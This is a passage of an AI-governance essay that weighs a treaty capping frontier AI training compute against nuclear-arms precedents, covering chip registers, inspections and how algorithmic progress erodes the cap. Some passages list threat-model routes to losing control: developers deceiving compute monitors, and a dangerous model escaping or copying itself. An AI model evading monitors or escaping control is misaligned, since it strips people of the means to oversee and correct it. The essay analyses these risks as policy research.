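| Supersonic airliners | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Strong encryption | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Superhuman AI | Partly | No | Yes, for now | Yes, for now | Partly | Partly | No |

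These ratings are rough, and they can't show which conditions matter most because the conditions come from the same cases. But biological weapons suggest that restraint can last without inspections when there is little to gain from cheating. These weapons need no scarce inputs and are hard to observe, yet the United States, which lost little by giving them up, kept its promise, while the Soviet Union cheated. The potential gains from superhuman AI are large, so a limit on it would probably need inspections at least as good as those for nuclear weapons.

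### How AI rates on each condition

Superhuman AI has partial substitutes. Narrow systems such as AlphaFold could provide some of the medical benefits, and today's general models already do a lot of paid work. But a government that expects superintelligence to be a decisive weapon won't see either as a replacement.

The payoff from AI is quick and certain enough that developers aren't discouraged. Maas, writing in Verfassungsblog, found that actors seemed more likely to drop a technology on their own when it needed many steps and offered nothing profitable along the way. AI companies sell a product at nearly every step. Superhuman AI may be far off, but Anthropic already earns billions without it.

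Only three companies, all American, build the leading AI models. Chinese developers are 6–7 months behind, and would be 13–14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. The American and Chinese governments could therefore regulate most frontier development, at least at first.

Chips are the scarce input for AI. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports this and adds that China's own supply chain is growing.

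A data centre with more than 100,000 top chips is hard to hide because of its size and power use, but outsiders can't tell from either what it is computing. Anthropic concedes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world can't see what goes on inside AI labs. It has begun to publish how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power.

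AI has done some visible harm, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, but nothing comparable to Hiroshima or Chernobyl. The people who would have to act also disagree about the danger. AI researchers give widely different estimates of the chance of extinction, and Trump rejects any slowdown. Maas judged in 2022 that the public was less averse to AI than to technologies that people had given up, though that may no longer be true in the United States.

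### What carries over from nuclear weapons

Researchers often look to nuclear history for guidance on AI. Hatz reviewed 43 works that do so and concluded that the comparison is useful even where governments can't copy nuclear policies. Researchers can draw on it for concepts such as deterrence, learn which approaches won't work, and use it to make ambitious proposals easier to take seriously. Several of the works also propose controlling chips as a scarce input, with governments tracking them as they now track uranium. But chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and a trained model can leak and spread in a way that has no nuclear parallel.

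The Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and a plan that locked in one country's lead in AI would probably look just as unfair to its rivals. The philosopher Toby Ord, one of the researchers in the review, draws another warning from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project. If secrets leaked even from Los Alamos, an AI company can't count on a lead long enough to leave its safety work until the end.

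Domestic safety rules for other technologies carry over to AI fairly well. Regulators could require AI developers to show that a project's risks are below a set level before going ahead with it, as nuclear regulators do. They could also require developers to report accidents and near misses.

Most writers who discuss an "IAEA for AI" doubt that anyone could simply copy the nuclear agency. The agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules, software changes much faster than reactors, and private companies lead AI development. Researchers disagree more about verification. Many are sceptical, but Baker thinks the difficulties could shrink to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled before, if governments concentrate on chips and develop verification methods early.

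Hatz counts even a failed comparison as a useful lesson. That is reasonable, but it makes the analogy almost impossible to discredit. The review also left out works that discuss the analogy without looking closely at a nuclear case, so it may underrepresent people who think the analogy is useless.

### How a treaty could enforce a limit

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have written a draft treaty based on controlling chips. They want it to last until people can build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. It would work like this:

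1. The United States and China lead a coalition, and each can veto its decisions. A technical body coordinates inspections. Other countries have a reason to join, because members can keep buying AI chips.
2. Members ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer has to submit its code and data in advance, use only approved methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs need no permission. Developers can spend at most 10²³ operations on further training of a model that predates the treaty.
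3. Within 120 days, members register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Small clusters may have to move to a larger monitored site. Inspectors track new chips from the factory onwards.
4. Inspectors check what registered chips are doing. They can install cameras, measure power use and rerun declared jobs. They can also insist on slow network cables, which are good enough for running a model but not for training one. Owners must switch off any chips that inspectors can't check.
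5. Members restrict research into better ways of training general AI, training spread over many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, stays legal. Inspectors interview researchers, and whistleblowers get protection.
6. If a country cheats or builds superintelligence outside the treaty, members can impose sanctions and, if those fail, disrupt the project by other means.

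The limit on clusters makes the limit on training harder to break. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a hobbyist could do small experiments, but a forbidden run would be impractical. Finding the clusters is harder. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with 10,000 chips, aren't sure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100.

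Military sites are also a problem, because the draft allows lighter inspections in the places where a rival would most expect cheating. It does this because states refuse inspections that expose their defences.

Research restrictions would require watching people as well as machines. The leading companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

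The draft lets people go on using existing models because, in August 2025, those models didn't seem able to do much to advance AI research. That assumption is now out of date, since OpenAI's agents do a substantial share of the company's shorter research tasks. To stop AI from improving AI, the coalition would have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them, which Scher and colleagues say would be more invasive.

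### How long a cap buys time

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They include research restrictions because a fixed cap on training compute gets weaker as methods improve. They use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, which would leave it at 1/243 of the original after five years. If it fell sixfold each year, it would be 1/7,776 after five years.

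The true rate is uncertain. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. (This is Peter Barnett, a colleague of Scher, and not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.)

Recent evidence suggests that better methods matter a great deal. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

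The next table shows how long it would take for a model trained within the treaty's cap of 10²⁴ operations to match one that needs 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ today, if research continued as before.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after five years | Cap keeps out a 10²⁵ model for | Cap keeps out a 10²⁶ model for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 1/243 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Sixfold | 1/7,776 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
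| Sixtyfold | 1/777,600,000 | 7 months | 1.1 years |

A sixtyfold rate is unlikely to last for five years. But even at the lowest rate, the cap alone would hold back today's capabilities for only a few years, though it would hold back more advanced ones for longer.

Small clusters would become a problem soon afterwards. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations on 16 H100s would take about 200 years today. If training efficiency tripled each year, it would take ten months after five years. If efficiency grew sixfold each year, it would take about nine days. Memory might still prevent this, because the draft limits unregistered clusters to 1,280 gigabytes, and the largest open models already fill about 1,000 gigabytes before any training starts. To keep pace with threefold yearly gains, inspectors would have to cut the limit from 16 chips to one within about two and a half years.

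On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for treaties that rely on verifying compute. Another user replied that Anthropic was describing most of its models, so the largest may have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

Research would probably not carry on as before, though, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

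software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If a treaty cut research compute to a tenth and left labour unchanged, progress would slow to 0.1^0.45, or about 35%, of its former speed. A threefold yearly gain would become roughly 1.5-fold, and the cap on training would keep out a 10²⁶ model for nearly 12 years instead of 4.2. AI systems also do some of the labour, so fewer chips would probably slow progress further. The exponents are one forecaster's estimates, but limits on research compute seem likely to make the cap last much longer, even if some banned kinds of research continued.

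Regulators could also lower a cap as methods improve. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said a threshold of 10²⁶ operations had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*.

Another option is to limit something closer to capability, such as the log-perplexity that Pachocki proposed. Kaplan objects that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its log-perplexity. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower log-perplexity than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but also scored lower on a capability index (137 against 149), so a limit on log-perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan prefers to combine several measures, including capability tests on finished models and resident auditors. But testing a finished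 model is too late if creating it is the danger. Compute is a crude measure, but inspectors can count it before training starts.

### How governments could lose the option

Barnett argues that governments may decide to restrain AI only after they have lost the ability to do it. He describes 15 changes that could weaken or end their control, in four groups:

- Chips spread to too many places, more countries learn to make them, or developers find ways to deceive the monitors.
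- Better methods make the cap ineffective, because developers can train dangerous models with less compute or across many small clusters.
- Someone trains a dangerous model, releases it, or loses control of one that can copy itself.
- Countries come to depend on AI, AI companies gain political power, or the great powers stop talking to each other.

The changes can reinforce each other. For example, better training methods weaken a treaty more if people can use them on thousands of untracked chips.

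Barnett considers five of the changes almost impossible to reverse: continued algorithmic progress, the arrival of a more efficient kind of AI, and the creation, release, and escape of a dangerous model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it afterwards. A developer also can't prove that it has deleted a model, because ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. South Africa dismantled its bombs and let inspectors account for the uranium, but nobody knows how to account for every copy of a model.

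A frontier model resembles a nuclear plant while a developer is training it, because training requires a large site and equipment that few companies can make. Once anyone can download the model, it is more like the encryption program PGP and much harder to restrain by treaty.

Barnett's argument is stronger for algorithms than for chips. Most AI computing power is still in fairly few large data centres, and governments could probably find more of the rest if they tried, but they can't make researchers forget a better training method. His weakest point is timing, because nobody knows how to recognise the point of no return. He takes this as a reason to act early, but it also means he can't show that we haven't already passed that point.

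The steps he recommends would be useful even to a government that only wanted to slow AI a little. Chips could report their location, small customers could rent computing power instead of buying chips, and developers could report capabilities and incidents. The United States and China could exchange information about their largest data centres. Keeping chipmaking in only a few countries would make chips easier to track, but export controls also push China to make its own.

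### Before a crisis or after one

Sceptics think this kind of planning is politically premature. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis calls proposals for an agreement on AI and biological weapons disconnected from reality. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026), he argues that rivals first have to see the same threat and agree that they need to deal with it, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban Missile Crisis. He also wants as few parties as possible, but none of these agreements would be worth much without China. He doubts that China is interested, except perhaps as a way to hamper American progress. In past talks on conventional weapons, he says, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own.

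Advocates of early action think waiting for a crisis would be a mistake. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Arms Control Today, 2026) describes an initiative whose organisers want governments, companies and security experts to shape the technology while they still have a choice. Scher and colleagues accept that there is no political will for their treaty, and propose building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency.

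The historical record favors Lewis's view of when governments act. The major agreements on weapons that states valued highly came after Hiroshima, and most came after the Cuban missile crisis. States did ban blinding lasers before any army used them, but they gave up very little. The agreements after Hiroshima could still work because nuclear bombs remained hard to make. But if the first AI catastrophe came from a model that anyone could download, governments might find the political will to act just as control became impossible.

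Governments can prepare for a treaty before they want one, much as seismologists could study how to detect nuclear tests before governments agreed to ban them. Developing chip registers and monitoring methods doesn't require the United States and China to agree on the danger. Lewis's worry about lopsided thresholds applies less to this draft treaty, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the permitted compute. The United States would still have more to lose, because it would give up its lead.

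### Whether AI's many uses make a ban harder

A common objection to comparing AI with nuclear weapons is that AI has uses throughout the economy. But hardly anyone proposes banning all AI, which would be about as realistic as banning electricity. Under the draft treaty, hospitals could keep their diagnostic systems, carmakers could seek permission for large training runs for self-driving cars, and everyone could keep using today's chatbots. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent for this approach, since it bans chemical weapons while a huge chemical industry operates under inspection.

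Chemical weapons controls are an imperfect precedent because factories can make fertiliser without making nerve gas, and the farmers who buy fertiliser have no use for nerve gas. A more capable general AI model does the same jobs as a permitted one, but better, so ordinary customers would want the forbidden model. They would probably soon ask for it, since Anthropic's customers already move quickly to its newest models.

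The cap also affects how narrow the ban is. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would not affect most AI companies, but it would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026. A limit of 10²⁴ would give more protection, but it would prevent companies from replacing many of today's ordinary commercial models with better ones. The ban would forbid much less than the objection assumes, but inspectors would have to enter data centres that serve banks, hospitals and shops to enforce it. They would have to inspect more of the economy as more of it came to run on AI.
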